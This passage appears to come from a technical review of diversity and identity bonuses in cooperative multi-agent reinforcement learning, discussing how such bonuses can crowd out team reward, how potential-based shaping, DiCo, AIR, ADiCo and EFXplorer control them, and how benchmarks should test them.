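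If agent 1 kept visiting until the classifier adapted, each agent would earn 1.75, which is more than either earns alone, but agent 1 can't learn this from its first visits. A separated agent gains immediately from joining its teammate only if R exceeds α·k, which requires a weight below 0.033. The bonus can therefore keep two agents apart at about half the weight at which separation becomes the better outcome.

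This trap covers a much wider range of weights with the logarithmic bonus. If the classifier is 99% certain which agent belongs in which room, an agent's bonus before weighting is 0.68 nats per step in its own room and −3.91 in its teammate's. At weights between about 0.007 and 0.049, a separated agent does not gain from a first visit to its teammate's room, even though separation is the worse outcome.

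The classifier can also discourage agents from exploring places that no agent has visited. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* explains that a classifier has too little training data to be accurate or confident about a new state, so an agent that reaches one receives a low bonus. In the worked example, an agent that leaves its own room for an unfamiliar one loses about α/2 per step if the classifier does no better than chance there. If the team could earn R only by meeting in that third room, the bonus would make the agents less likely to discover that reward.

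### When an added reward is guaranteed to be safe

Researchers have known for decades that an added reward can distract an agent from its task. Klassen (2016), in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simple example. A cyclist gets a reward of -1 on every step and 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives -1, so the cyclist gains 1 from every round trip and can collect more reward by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

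In an experiment that Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of added reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and pays the agent for changes in potential:

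F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based reward shaping*. If the cyclist's potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step forward adds 3 to the reward and a step back subtracts 3. A round trip still lowers the total reward by 2, as it did before shaping.

The proof rests on a cancellation. Over an episode of N steps, each potential that the agent gains on one step is subtracted on the next, so the discounted total of the added rewards is

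γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

The second term depends only on where the agent started. The first vanishes if the task never ends and γ is below 1, or if the designer sets the potential of the last state to zero. The total is then the same whatever the agent does, so the policies that were optimal before the change remain optimal.

EOI's bonus is not potential-based, because it rewards the level of recognisability instead of changes in it. In the worked example, an agent in a room of its own receives α on each of the 30 steps, with no later deduction. A potential-based version would give the agent one bonus for becoming recognisable and deduct the same amount when it stopped being recognisable or the episode ended, so agents standing together would not miss out on a bonus at every step. CDS and R3DM also reward being different at every step, without a matching deduction.

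Diversity bonuses also differ from Ng and colleagues' setting because they depend on a classifier that keeps changing, while Ng and colleagues' potential depends only on the state. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) note in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that intrinsic rewards almost never fit the standard model, in which a reward depends on a single transition from one state to the next.

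That alone wouldn't rule out a guarantee. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the cancellation still holds when potentials change during learning, as long as each shaping reward uses the states' potentials at the time the agent visited them. Forbes and colleagues extended the result to potentials that depend on almost anything, including an agent's whole training history. They also developed ways to convert an existing intrinsic reward into potential-based form. In two small single-agent environments, these conversions stopped the agent from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training. Their proof requires that the intrinsic reward not depend on the agent's future actions.

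A bonus outside the guarantee isn't always harmful. Ng and colleagues proved a partial converse, that only potential-based additions preserve the optimal policies, but *Reward Shaping* points out that it relies on an assumption about the environment's transitions. In the worked example, a weight of 0.02 leaves the best joint behaviour unchanged, but without a guarantee the designer has to check this for each task. Bettini and colleagues control diversity through the network's structure instead of a reward, because a diversity reward alters the objective and may need retuning for each new task.

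### A changed optimum or a misled search

The guarantee covers only which behaviour is best, so agents can still fail to learn it. If a single agent uses a standard algorithm that explores enough, a misleading potential only slows learning. With several agents, it can change which behaviour they end up learning, because each agent's exploration affects what the others experience.

In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved that potential-based rewards leave the Nash equilibria of a multi-agent task unchanged, and showed how agents can still do worse. In their game, agent 1 chooses between a safe route, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, each agent chooses *a* or *b*, and they get 10 if they match and −10 if they don't.

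Devlin and Kudenko trained agents 100 times under each of four reward schemes:

| Added reward | What the agents learned | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | To match on the risky route, in 72% of cases | 10 when they match |
| A potential that favours matching | To match, in 100% of cases | 10 |
| A potential that favours mismatching | To take the safe route | 9 |
| A reward of 30 for mismatching, not potential-based | To mismatch | −10 |

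The last two rows show two different kinds of harm. In the last row, the added reward changed the optimum. Reaching the risky choice added 10 to the reward, so mismatching brought 30 in total and matching only 20, and the agents correctly learned to mismatch.

In the row above, matching was still the best the agents could do, even counting the added reward, but they never learned to match. The potential changed what they explored. It may have led them to mismatch early on, so that agent 1 learned to avoid the risky route altogether. They also converged steadily and quickly, after 10,000 episodes compared with 29,000 for the agents without an added reward, so the designer couldn't have detected the problem by watching convergence.

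The worked example with two agents has both kinds of harm, depending on the bonus weight:

| Bonus weight | Better outcome, counting the bonus | If the agents have already separated |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.033 | Standing together | An agent gains at once by joining its teammate |
| 0.033 to 0.067 | Standing together | An agent loses at first by joining its teammate |
| Above 0.067 | Standing apart | An agent loses by joining its teammate |

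The bonus steers the search in the wrong direction in the middle row and changes the optimum in the bottom row. A team whose agents have separated earns no team reward in either case, so a designer can't tell from a plot of team reward which problem the team has.

The table also doesn't show when agents that already stand together will separate. At a weight of 0.2, which Jiang and Lu used in their maze with MAAC, two agents standing together earn 4 each and could earn 6 each by separating. But if the classifier gives an agent only a 50% chance of being recognised in an empty room, a first visit there earns only 3. A team that discovers R early may therefore keep earning it for some time, even though the training reward favours separation.

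### What agents would have learned without the bonus

Crowding out is a loss relative to training without the bonus, rather than to the best possible behaviour, which agents often miss even when trained on team reward alone. Devlin and Kudenko's agents failed to match in 28% of cases with nothing added to their reward.

Jiang and Lu describe two cameras that have to capture two moving targets, each worth a reward of 1 to the team. One target is closer and slower, so both cameras learn to pursue it first. From then on they rarely explore pursuing the other target, and they may not have time to capture one after the other. A bonus that sends the cameras after different targets can raise the team's reward from 1 to 2.

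A bonus that changes the optimum can still leave a team better off than having no bonus. Suppose a large weight makes each camera spend so much time in recognisable positions that it misses its target one time in five. The team then averages 1.6, which is less than the possible 2 but more than the 1 it would have earned without the bonus. This is not crowding out, although a smaller weight might raise the average further.

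An added reward can sometimes help even when it contains no useful advice. In their 2012 paper, Devlin and Kudenko repeated the matching game with a safe route worth 5, and gave the agents potentials that changed at random throughout training. Some were five times as large as the best task reward. Without potentials, the agents learned to match in fewer than 10% of cases. They did so more often with random potentials, even when these were biased towards mismatching. The random rewards changed what the agents explored, and their potential-based form ensured that mismatching never became an equilibrium.

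A reward for separating can also be potential-based. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tested several potential-based rewards in simulated football, including one for keeping a minimum distance from teammates and one for playing particular roles. The designers chose differences they expected to help, whereas a mutual-information bonus rewards any difference that a classifier can detect.

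The case for a diversity bonus is strongest when agents fail to discover a behaviour that requires them to differ, as with the cameras. It is much weaker when the agents have to meet, because the bonus then rewards them for avoiding the behaviour they need to discover. In *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Patel (2026) found a similar dependence on the task, using a method that adjusts a team's level of diversity during training. Across six configurations of two cooperative tasks, the method kept diversity low where identical policies were beneficial and higher where the agents needed different ones.

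## How to keep the bonus from overriding the task

The easiest way to restrain a diversity bonus is to lower its weight. If that isn't enough, a designer can use agent identity only to guide exploration, build a fixed amount of difference into the policies, or let agents explore only as long as the team reward doesn't drop. These methods take progressively more work to implement, and nearly all of them still require the designer to choose a number.

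### Choosing a weight and fading it out

Whether a weight is large depends on the task's reward and the length of an episode. Under EOI, being fully recognisable is worth an extra α·T·(1 − 1/n) per episode, for n agents and T steps. Let R be the smallest amount of team reward that the designer would mind losing. To hold the extra bonus to a fraction f of R, the designer can set

α = f·R / (T·(1 − 1/n))

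For four agents, 100 steps, R = 1 and f = 0.1, this gives a weight of about 0.0013, far below the weights that Jiang and Lu used.

This rule limits how much team reward an agent can profitably give up, but it doesn't help before the agents have found that reward, when they learn only from the bonus. A weight this small may also do too little to change what they explore. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) show that a weight can be too small or too large. They added a bonus for reaching new places to a task where eight agents, four at each end of a corridor, must swap sides, but only two can use the corridor at once. A weight of 0.1 worked well, while 0.02 and 1 gave worse results.

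The right weight also changes during training. Zhou, Zhang and Fan (2024), in *AIR*, point out that it depends on the size of the agents' value estimates, which differ between tasks and shift as the agents improve. A program could set the weight in proportion to the team's recent rewards, but in a task with sparse rewards, the weight would start near zero, when the bonus is most useful.

Fading the bonus to zero, as Jiang and Lu did in their larger games, leaves team reward as the only objective at the end of training. The starting weight determines how long the agents have to unlearn bad habits. In the earlier example, where two agents must stand together for 30 steps, separated agents gain immediately from reuniting only when the weight is below 0.033. If the weight falls linearly from 0.05 to zero, it is below that threshold for the last two thirds of training. Starting from 0.2 leaves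 only the last sixth, when the agents may be exploring very little.

### Using identity to guide exploration

AIR, short for adaptive exploration via identity recognition, also trains a classifier to guess which agent is acting, but it doesn't add the classifier's output to the reward. It changes only which actions the agents try during training. Agent k chooses the action u with the highest value of

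Q_k(τ, u) − α·ln q(k | τ, u)

where τ is its trajectory so far, Q_k is its value function from QMIX, and q is the classifier's probability that agent k is the one acting. The number α is a *temperature*, which can be positive or negative.

Suppose an agent values going left at 1.0 and going right at 0.9. The classifier would identify the agent with probability 0.8 if it went left and 0.2 if it went right. With a temperature of 0.1, the two actions score 1.02 and 1.06, so the agent goes right, which is unusual for it. With a temperature of −0.1, they score 0.98 and 0.74, so it goes left and is easier to recognise. A positive temperature makes each agent depart from its own habits, and a negative one makes the agents differ from each other.

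The value functions still learn from team reward alone, so a bad temperature doesn't change what they estimate. But it can distort the experience they learn from. For example, agents that never try standing together can't learn how much team reward it brings.

The temperature adjusts automatically during training, rising when the agents are easier to recognise than their recent average and falling when they are harder. Zhou and colleagues derive this rule from a constrained optimisation problem in which the temperature can't be negative, so the derivation doesn't cover negative temperatures, which make agents differ from each other. The rule also doesn't use the team reward, so it changes the temperature in the same way whether becoming recognisable has helped or harmed the team.

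Zhou and colleagues tested AIR on six StarCraft maps and three football scenarios, with five training runs each. AIR came first on five of the maps and just behind RODE, a role-based method, on the sixth, corridor. It clearly led in the two harder football scenarios. In one run on corridor, the temperature was positive for about the first two million steps and then turned negative. Later in that run, the agents' trajectories started close together and then separated.

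On two maps, a version of AIR whose temperature could only be positive and one whose temperature could only be negative both did substantially worse than the full method. This suggests that a constant push towards recognisable behaviour is worse than one that comes and goes. But the experiments didn't compare AIR with an identity bonus like EOI or CDS, so they don't show whether guiding exploration works better than adding such a bonus to the reward.

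### DiCo: fixing the amount of difference

In DiCo, short for diversity control, the designer chooses how different the agents should be, and the structure of their policies enforces that amount without a diversity bonus. The agents train only on the task's reward, so they can't earn more by becoming easier to tell apart.

DiCo measures difference with System Neural Diversity (SND), the average distance between agents' policies introduced earlier. For n agents and a set O of observations,

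SND = 2 / (n(n − 1)·|O|) · Σ_{i<j} Σ_{o∈O} W₂(π_i(o), π_j(o))

The Wasserstein distance W₂ has a simple form when each policy outputs a normal distribution with independent components:

W₂ = √(‖μ_i − μ_j‖² + ‖σ_i − σ_j‖²)

Here μ and σ are the lists of means and standard deviations. If the policies are deterministic, W₂ is the distance between the two actions.

Unlike mutual information with identity, SND has no ceiling at ln n, so it keeps growing as the agents' actions move apart. It also compares what agents would do given the *same* observation, so two agents with identical policies have an SND of zero even if they are working in different rooms, where EOI's classifier could easily tell them apart.

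To control SND, Bettini and colleagues write each agent's policy as a shared part plus a rescaled individual part:

π_i(o) = π_h(o) + (SND_target / SND_now)·d_i(o)

The shared network produces π_h, agent i's own network produces d_i, and SND_now is the diversity of the individual parts before rescaling.

Suppose that, for some observation, the shared part is 0.5 and two agents' individual parts are +0.2 and −0.2, which are 0.4 apart. If the target distance is 0.1, DiCo multiplies the individual parts by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which gives +0.05 and −0.05. The agents' actions are then 0.55 and 0.45, which are 0.1 apart. If the individual networks doubled their outputs, the factor would halve and the actions would stay the same.

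The general proof follows the same steps. Subtracting one agent's output from another's cancels the shared part. The factor multiplies every remaining distance equally, so it also multiplies their average, making it equal to the target.

The target applies to an average, so agents can differ more in some situations than in others, and training on the task's reward determines which. Suppose two observations are equally common, and two agents' individual parts are +0.2 and −0.2 for the first observation but zero for the second. The average distance is 0.2, so a target of 0.1 scales the individual parts by a factor of 0.5. The agents' actions are then 0.2 apart for the first observation and identical for the second.

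The program estimates SND_now from batches of training data and smooths the estimate over time, so the measured diversity fluctuates around the target. Limits on the agents' actions can also make the measured diversity higher than the actual diversity. If actions can't exceed 1, and one agent outputs 1 while the other outputs 5, SND includes a distance of 4 although both agents do the same thing. Bettini and colleagues prevent this by penalising outputs outside the allowed range, so DiCo sometimes needs an extra loss term.

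DiCo's guarantee also depends on continuous actions, such as forces and velocities. Büchi and colleagues note that their version of the rescaling would hold only approximately for discrete actions, because the softmax that produces the probabilities isn't linear. So DiCo can't directly replace CDS in a StarCraft battle, where QPLEX agents choose from a list of actions.

### When more difference helped and when less did

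Bettini and colleagues trained teams with different targets, and compared them with teams that had the same networks but no rescaling. In addition to the chasing task described earlier, they used these five, with three or four training runs for each setting:

| Task | Agents | Effect of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, each agent to its own goal | 2 | Reward rose with the target, but learning became unstable at 1.5 |
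| Dispersion, with one food item per agent | 4 | A target of 6 beat both 0 and no rescaling |
| Sampling, where agents spread out over an area | 3 | A target of 5 beat both 0 and no rescaling |
| Navigation, both agents to one goal | 2 | A target of 0 was best, and reward fell as the target rose |
| Reverse Transport, where agents push a package from inside | 4 | Targets of 0 and 0.1 learned fastest, and 1.2 did worse than no rescaling |

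In Dispersion, identical agents moved from one food item to the next as a group. Agents without rescaling split up, but two of them sometimes went for the same item. With a target of 6, each agent went straight to a different item.

The fourth row is the clearest case of harm. Both agents needed to reach the same place, so the best policy had an SND of zero. At low positive targets, the agents behaved differently mostly when far from the goal, where this did little harm. At a target of 1 they couldn't do this, and only one agent reached the goal. The agents without rescaling learned the best policy, but more slowly than those with a target of 0 or 0.1.

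Leaving the reward unchanged therefore doesn't guarantee that the team will earn more of it. An exact target is in one respect stricter than a bonus, because a positive SND target prevents agents from behaving identically everywhere, however much reward they lose. With a small diversity bonus, they can still do so if the task rewards it enough.

When the target was 1.5 and each agent had its own goal, the agents had to act differently almost everywhere. They never experienced acting alike where both needed to move in the same direction, so they couldn't learn to differ mainly where differing was useful.

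### The difficulty of choosing a target

With DiCo, the designer chooses a target level of diversity instead of a bonus weight. A target is easier to interpret because the designer can measure any trained team's diversity and compare it with the target. But the best targets in these experiments ranged from 0 to 6, so a target that works for one task is a poor guide to what will work for another.

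Bettini and colleagues suggest training teams at several targets, or training one without rescaling and measuring its SND. For deterministic policies with limited actions, one can also calculate the highest possible SND. If two agents each choose two numbers between −1 and 1, for example, it is 2√2, or about 2.83. (The paper describes this calculation as a convex problem for standard solvers, but it maximises a convex function, which such solvers generally can't do. The maximum lies at the corners of the action range, so for a small team it is enough to check those.)

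A floor or a ceiling restricts agents less than an exact target does. With a ceiling of 0.1, the program would rescale agents whose actions are 0.4 apart but would not change agents whose actions are 0.05 apart. A ceiling seems better for a designer worried about too much difference, because it still allows the agents to behave identically.

Bettini and colleagues also outline a controller that trains a team, compares its performance with a desired level, adjusts the diversity target and trains again. With positive settings, however, the controller raises the target when performance stays too low, which would make performance worse in the task with one shared goal. The designer would have to reverse the direction of the adjustment, which requires knowing beforehand whether diversity helps.

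Even a careful search for the right diversity target may not be enough. Büchi and colleagues tried DiCo with a range of targets and reported the best one for each task. With those targets, DiCo completed about 80% of episodes in their version of Dispersion and almost none in football. They attribute the gap to DiCo's fixed link between agents and behaviours, which no choice of target can remove.

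### Different targets within and between groups

A single target treats all pairs of agents alike. If seven robots have to catch two runners, though, robots chasing the same runner may need to act together, while the two groups need to act differently. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Diversity Control*, divide the agents into groups before training and replace SND with

(1 − w)·(average distance within groups) + w·(average distance between groups)

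The rest works as in DiCo. The program rescales the individual parts of the policies until this weighted total equals the target. The designer chooses the target, the groups and the weight w, which the paper calls the Diversity Structure Factor.

For two groups of two agents, ordinary SND is this formula with w = 2/3, because four of the six pairs are between groups. If DiCo's target is 0.3, the average distance between the groups can then be anything from 0.225 to 0.45, depending on how much the agents differ within their groups. With w = 0.9, the range narrows to 0.27 to 0.33. A high w therefore keeps the distance between the groups close to the target, but doesn't maximize it.

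A high w also doesn't make the members of a group act alike. Yang and colleagues' formula fixes only the weighted total of diversity within and between groups, although they describe their method as minimising the first and maximising the second. With w = 0.9, differences within a group count for very little, so the formula barely restricts them. The members of a group still have to learn to cooperate from the task's reward.

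The researchers compared structured control with DiCo in two chasing games, using at least four training runs and a target of 0.3 for both methods. In the first game, five, six or seven pursuers chased two escapees. Structured control raised the average reward by up to 47.1%, and the average number of captures per episode from 41.7 to 61.3. DiCo's pursuers often all followed one escapee, while those using structured control split into two groups. In the second game, pursuers had to wear down each escapee's shield, and structured control shortened episodes by up to 12.82%.

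These gains are large, but the comparison favors structured control in two ways. First, the number of groups matched the number of escapees, which gave the method information about how to divide the work that DiCo's diversity measure didn't use. Second, Yang and colleagues don't report trying other targets for DiCo in these games, although doubling the target from 0.3 to 0.6 almost doubled the reward in Bettini and colleagues' chasing task.

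### Letting team reward set the target

ADiCo (adaptive diversity control) keeps DiCo's single target but adjusts it during training. Patel and Jerath do this with *extremum-seeking control*, an engineering technique for finding a machine's best setting without a model of how the machine works. The controller moves the setting slightly up and down and measures whether performance moves with it.

Each cycle has four steps:

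1. The program adds a small wave, a·sin(φ), to the current target.
2. The agents train on 60,000 steps of experience with that target.
3. The program runs the new policies for 200 episodes and calculates their average return.
4. It filters out slow changes in the return, multiplies what remains by the same wave, smooths the result and moves the target in that direction.

The multiplication in the last step determines which way the controller moves the target. If returns tend to be higher when the wave is positive, the products are positive on average and the target rises; it falls if returns are higher when the wave is negative. The first filter is necessary because returns normally improve as agents learn, whatever the target is.

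Patel and Jerath tested ADiCo with three agents and five training runs per setting. In Navigation, the number of goals varied from one to three. The table shows the SND at which ADiCo settled and the SND of a version that stopped adjusting the target once it seemed to have settled.

| Goals | ADiCo | Version that stops adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 0 | About 0 |
| 2 | About 0.8 | About 0.9 |
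| 3 | 1.2 to 1.3 | About 1.0 |

In the Balance task, three agents hold up a platform and carry a package on it to a goal. ADiCo kept diversity low for all three package weights and performed as well as DiCo with a diversity target of zero. Agents without a diversity target became more diverse as their reward declined, and their performance collapsed with the heaviest package. These agents had no diversity bonus, so a team can become too diverse without one.

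Across both tasks, ADiCo did about as well as DiCo with the best of nine fixed targets. The search takes nine training runs of 12 million steps each, while ADiCo needs one. Even with its test episodes, which add up to 4 million steps, ADiCo takes far fewer steps than the search. But the designer has to set the size and frequency of the wave, two filters, the speed of adjustment and an upper limit for the target.

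With three goals, ADiCo reached the same range of diversity from starting targets of 0, 0.5 and 1.0. It also finished episodes faster than DiCo with its best fixed target, 1.0. The search for that target had included 1.3, close to where ADiCo settled, so part of the benefit may come from varying the target during training rather than from its final value. The version that stopped adjusting also had longer episodes with three goals, but it stopped both the wave and the updates, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

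Unlike AIR's temperature, ADiCo's target responds directly to team reward. But team reward is a noisy signal, because returns also change as the agents learn or as opponents adapt. The controller can settle on a target that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. If the team earns nothing at any nearby target, the controller has no signal to follow.

### Exploring only while the task return holds up

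Constrained optimisation puts the priority of the task into the training problem itself. Son and colleagues ask each agent to explore as much as possible, provided that the team's return doesn't fall:

maximise Σ_i J_int(π_i) subject to J_task(π) ≥ J_task(π_old)

Here J_int is an agent's total exploration bonus, J_task is the team's return from the task, and π_old is the joint policy before the update.

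A common way to solve such problems is to add λ times the change in task return to the exploration bonus. The weight λ adjusts automatically, rising when task performance falls. It is still sensitive to its starting value. In Son and colleagues' tests, λ had to start at 1 because coordination collapsed when it started at 0.2. It also changes only once per batch of experience, so it can't turn exploration on at one step and off at the next.

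Their own method, EFXplorer, uses the *epigraph form* of the problem. This gives each agent an exploration budget z_i and makes the budgets as large as possible while some policy satisfies, for every agent,

min{J_task(π) − J_task(π_old), J_int(π_i) − z_i} ≥ 0

The minimum can't be negative, so the task return must not fall and the agent must meet its budget.

During training, the program makes a similar comparison at every step. It estimates the *task advantage*, which is how much better the team's action was than the old policy's average result. It also estimates the agent's *exploration surplus*, which is the bonus it expects to collect over the rest of the episode minus what remains of its budget. If the task advantage is smaller, the agent learns from the task. Otherwise, it learns from the bonus.

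Suppose an action lowers the team's return by 0.2. If the agent's surplus is 0.5, the agent learns from that drop, and the action becomes less likely however much bonus it brought. But if the agent is behind on its budget, with a surplus of −1, it learns from the bonus, and the action can become more likely. In the practical algorithm, then, the task has priority only while the agent is keeping up with its budget.

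After each round, the program finds the episode with the most exploration among those whose team return exceeded a running reference level, and moves the exploration budgets towards the amounts in that episode. If no episode qualifies, the budgets stay the same. This provides some protection, because agents have to explore only about as much as they did in a recent episode that went well.

Son and colleagues prove that the team's return can't fall if every action the new policy might take has a task advantage of zero or more. Training only approximates this condition, using estimated advantages and experience from the old policy. They also derive an upper limit on the error from using old experience. This limit grows with the number of agents and with how much each agent's policy changes in one update.

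In experiments with five training runs each, EFXplorer did better than standard algorithms, other exploration methods and DiCo with a target chosen from eight values. The tasks included the corridor, StarCraft-like battles and several in which agents push or balance objects. Adaptive budgets also did better than fixed ones, because a budget of zero suppressed exploration and a very high one disrupted coordination. The designer still has to choose how fast the budgets change, and the researchers used rates from 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the task. Training took about 1.7 times as long as with MAPPO, the algorithm EFXplorer builds on.

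EFXplorer rewards novelty by giving each agent a bonus at every step equal to the learned distance in time between its current state and the nearest state it has already visited in that episode. Two agents that follow the same new route can both receive the bonus, so it doesn't reward them for being different from each other.

In principle, a designer could use an identity bonus instead, but the constraint wouldn't prevent crowding out. The constraint compares the team's return with that of its previous policy, while crowding out is a loss relative to what the team would have learned without the bonus. For example, if two agents must meet to earn anything and have never met, their return is already zero and can't fall, so the constraint would let an identity bonus drive them apart. Son and colleagues tested several other exploration bonuses, but none based on identity.

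## How to test whether the bonus helped

The direct test for crowding out is to train the same team with and without the bonus. Benchmarks rarely do this. They compare whole methods, which usually differ from their backbones in more than the bonus.

The broadest independent comparison of this kind is *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, which covers 11 algorithms and 21 tasks, with five training runs each. In it, Papadopoulos and colleagues built EOI on MAA2C, an actor-critic method with one critic for the whole team, and CDS on QPLEX.

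The tasks make very different demands. In these foraging tasks, agents must load an item at the same moment, and a team can earn at most 1. Warehouse robots fetch and deliver shelves. In Spread, N agents must cover N landmarks without colliding. Overcooked is the soup kitchen described earlier. In Pistonball, a row of pistons moves a ball to the left wall. In this version of Pressure Plate, each agent has its own plate, which holds a door open for the others.

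The table shows each team's average return, taken from the best policies near the end of training, with the 75% confidence interval.

| Task | EOI | MAA2C | CDS | QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 8×8 grid, 3 agents | 0.00 | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.63 ± 0.48 |
| Foraging, 30×30 grid, 7 agents | 0.04 | 0.71 ± 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tiny warehouse, 2 robots | 6.58 ± 3.92 | 2.25 ± 0.62 | 4.00 ± 2.30 | 0.61 ± 0.45 |
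| Tiny warehouse, 4 robots | 12.1 ± 4.6 | 6.9 ± 7.1 | 27.4 ± 6.9 | 11.7 ± 10.8 |
| Spread, 5 agents | −5,817 ± 20 | −2,313 ± 222 | −1,642 ± 15 | −1,801 ± 194 |
| Spread, 8 agents | −13,211 ± 5,660 | −5,962 ± 66 | −6,251 ± 15 | −13,260 ± 6,200 |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room | 280 ± 0 | 287 ± 9 | 187 ± 133 | 87 ± 123 |
| Overcooked, Asymmetric Advantages | 1.6 ± 0.6 | 488 ± 108 | 70 ± 70 | 0 |
| Pistonball | 948 ± 43 | 991 ± 0 | 416 ± 284 | 991 ± 0 |
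| Pressure Plate, 4 agents | −3,051 ± 1,126 | −282 ± 202 | −1,926 ± 261 | −652 ± 9 |

EOI scored below MAA2C on 17 of the 21 tasks, above it on three and level with it on one. Their intervals are separate in 11 of the 17 losses but in none of the three gains. CDS was more evenly matched with QPLEX, scoring higher on eight tasks, lower on nine and the same on four.

With five runs, the usual 95% interval would be about twice as wide as the 75% interval reported here, so some of these gaps are less certain than they look. A score like QPLEX's 0.63 ± 0.48 probably means that some runs solved the task and others earned nothing.

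### Does individuality explain EOI's losses?

Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute EOI's inconsistency to its "emphasis on individuality", which they think can hinder full cooperation. If that's right, EOI should hurt performance most on tasks where agents have to act together and do better on tasks where they need to spread out.

The foraging and warehouse results fit this. EOI earned almost no reward in most of the foraging tasks, where agents have to meet. In the warehouse tasks, where each robot can deliver shelves alone, EOI scored higher than MAA2C in two of the three.

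Spread and Pressure Plate are exceptions, because EOI did worse than MAA2C in both even though agents need to stand in different places. In Spread with five agents, EOI's average return was two and a half times as far below zero as MAA2C's. The best plan in Spread is for each agent to take its own landmark, so an identity bonus should suit it about as well as the four-room maze. In Pressure Plate, EOI's average return was more than ten times as far below zero as MAA2C's.

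Me-first behaviour also makes it hard to explain the result in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, where EOI scored 1.6 against MAA2C's 488. Each cook is in a separate room and its observation includes its position, so a classifier can identify the cooks whatever they do. The bonus therefore gives them hardly any reason to change their behaviour, and a general training failure is a more likely cause of the low score.

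The published settings suggest some candidates. Papadopoulos and colleagues took EOI's settings from its original authors and MAA2C's from a software library's defaults, without extensive tuning, and report that preliminary trials showed no significant differences. EOI had 128 hidden units and collected experience from one copy of the game, while MAA2C had 64 hidden units and used ten copies at once. Both learned from batches of ten episodes, so EOI may have reused each episode in many updates, after the policy that produced it had changed. In Spread with four or five agents, MAA2C had a separate network for each agent while EOI's agents shared one, which is a serious handicap when agents need to go to different places.

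The list of settings omits EOI's bonus weight, so we can't calculate whether the bonus was large enough to rival the team reward. A Spread episode lasts 25 steps, so even a weight of 1 would add at most 25 per agent, compared with a shortfall of about 3,500. But the program rescaled rewards during training, so these raw numbers may not reflect the balance between bonus and team reward that the agents learned from.

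CDS and QPLEX differed even more. CDS used the Adam optimiser and reduced its random actions over 50,000 steps, while QPLEX used RMSProp and did so over 200,000. CDS's network was also twice as wide and had no identity input. The tuned-QMIX study found that the optimiser and the exploration schedule could each greatly change results on a StarCraft map. So CDS's gain in the four-robot warehouse and its loss in Pistonball may have little to do with its bonus.

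Papadopoulos and colleagues think CDS was steadier than EOI because CDS also lets agents share their most useful experience. The ablations in the CDS paper also suggest this. But no run in the benchmark changed only the bonus, so the benchmark can't confirm this explanation.

### What was wrong with the StarCraft maps

CDS, MAVEN and the role-based methods are known largely for their results on SMAC. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) found in *SMACv2* that agents can win many SMAC battles without observing them. They trained "open-loop" policies, which received only the agent's index and the current step number. With MAPPO, these policies did as well as ordinary ones on four maps, including 2s3z and 3s5z, and won often on several others. Each map always starts with the same units in much the same places, and little that happens afterwards is random, so a team can memorise a sequence of moves.

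They also tried to predict QMIX's team value with all state and observation features hidden. For most of an episode, the error was only 5% to 10% of the average value.

On a fixed map, an agent's index determines where it starts and often which unit it controls, so an agent can be both recognisable and successful by repeating one routine. An identity bonus that helps agents find such routines may not help a team that has to adapt.

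The criticism doesn't apply to every result, though. Open-loop policies couldn't learn to win on corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z or 5m_vs_6m, and MAVEN and CDS had some of their best-known successes on the first two. On those maps, untuned baselines are the bigger concern.

SMACv2 randomises the units and their starting positions, and gives each unit type its true sight and attack range. The open-loop policy failed on all of its maps. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) later found that one agent's private information helped predict a teammate's actions in two thirds of the old maps tested and in the same proportion of maps in the new style. Agents coordinated their simultaneous actions on four of the nine old maps but on none of the three new ones. SMACv2 is therefore a good test for memorised routines, but it may be a poor test of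 whether a bonus stops agents from acting together.

The choice of maps can also change how two methods compare. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reanalysed published runs on 14 StarCraft maps, where QMIX was better than VDN overall. On a plausible-looking subset of six maps, the two performed equally well and VDN learned faster. A designer should choose the test tasks before seeing any results.

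### Train the same method with a weight of zero

The most useful extra run sets the bonus weight to zero and keeps the rest of the method the same, including the network, optimiser, exploration schedule, number of parallel games and training budget. Gorsane and colleagues point out that even the number of parallel games can change results significantly. About 40% of the papers from 2021 in their survey had no ablation.

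For a method like CDS, the zero-weight run keeps the private layers and the penalty on them, so it differs from the plain backbone, and both are worth running. Suppose the backbone wins 50% of battles, the zero-weight version 70% and the full method 60%. The architecture raised the win rate by 20 points and the bonus lowered it by 10. Comparing the full method with the backbone alone would show only a 10-point gain and hide the crowding out.

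Lower team reward at a positive bonus weight than at zero, after equal training, is the sign of crowding out. The evidence is stronger if reward keeps falling as the weight increases across several values. If only the largest weights do worse than zero, a smaller bonus may still be useful. The zero-weight run needs its own tuning, because settings chosen with the bonus on may not suit training without it.

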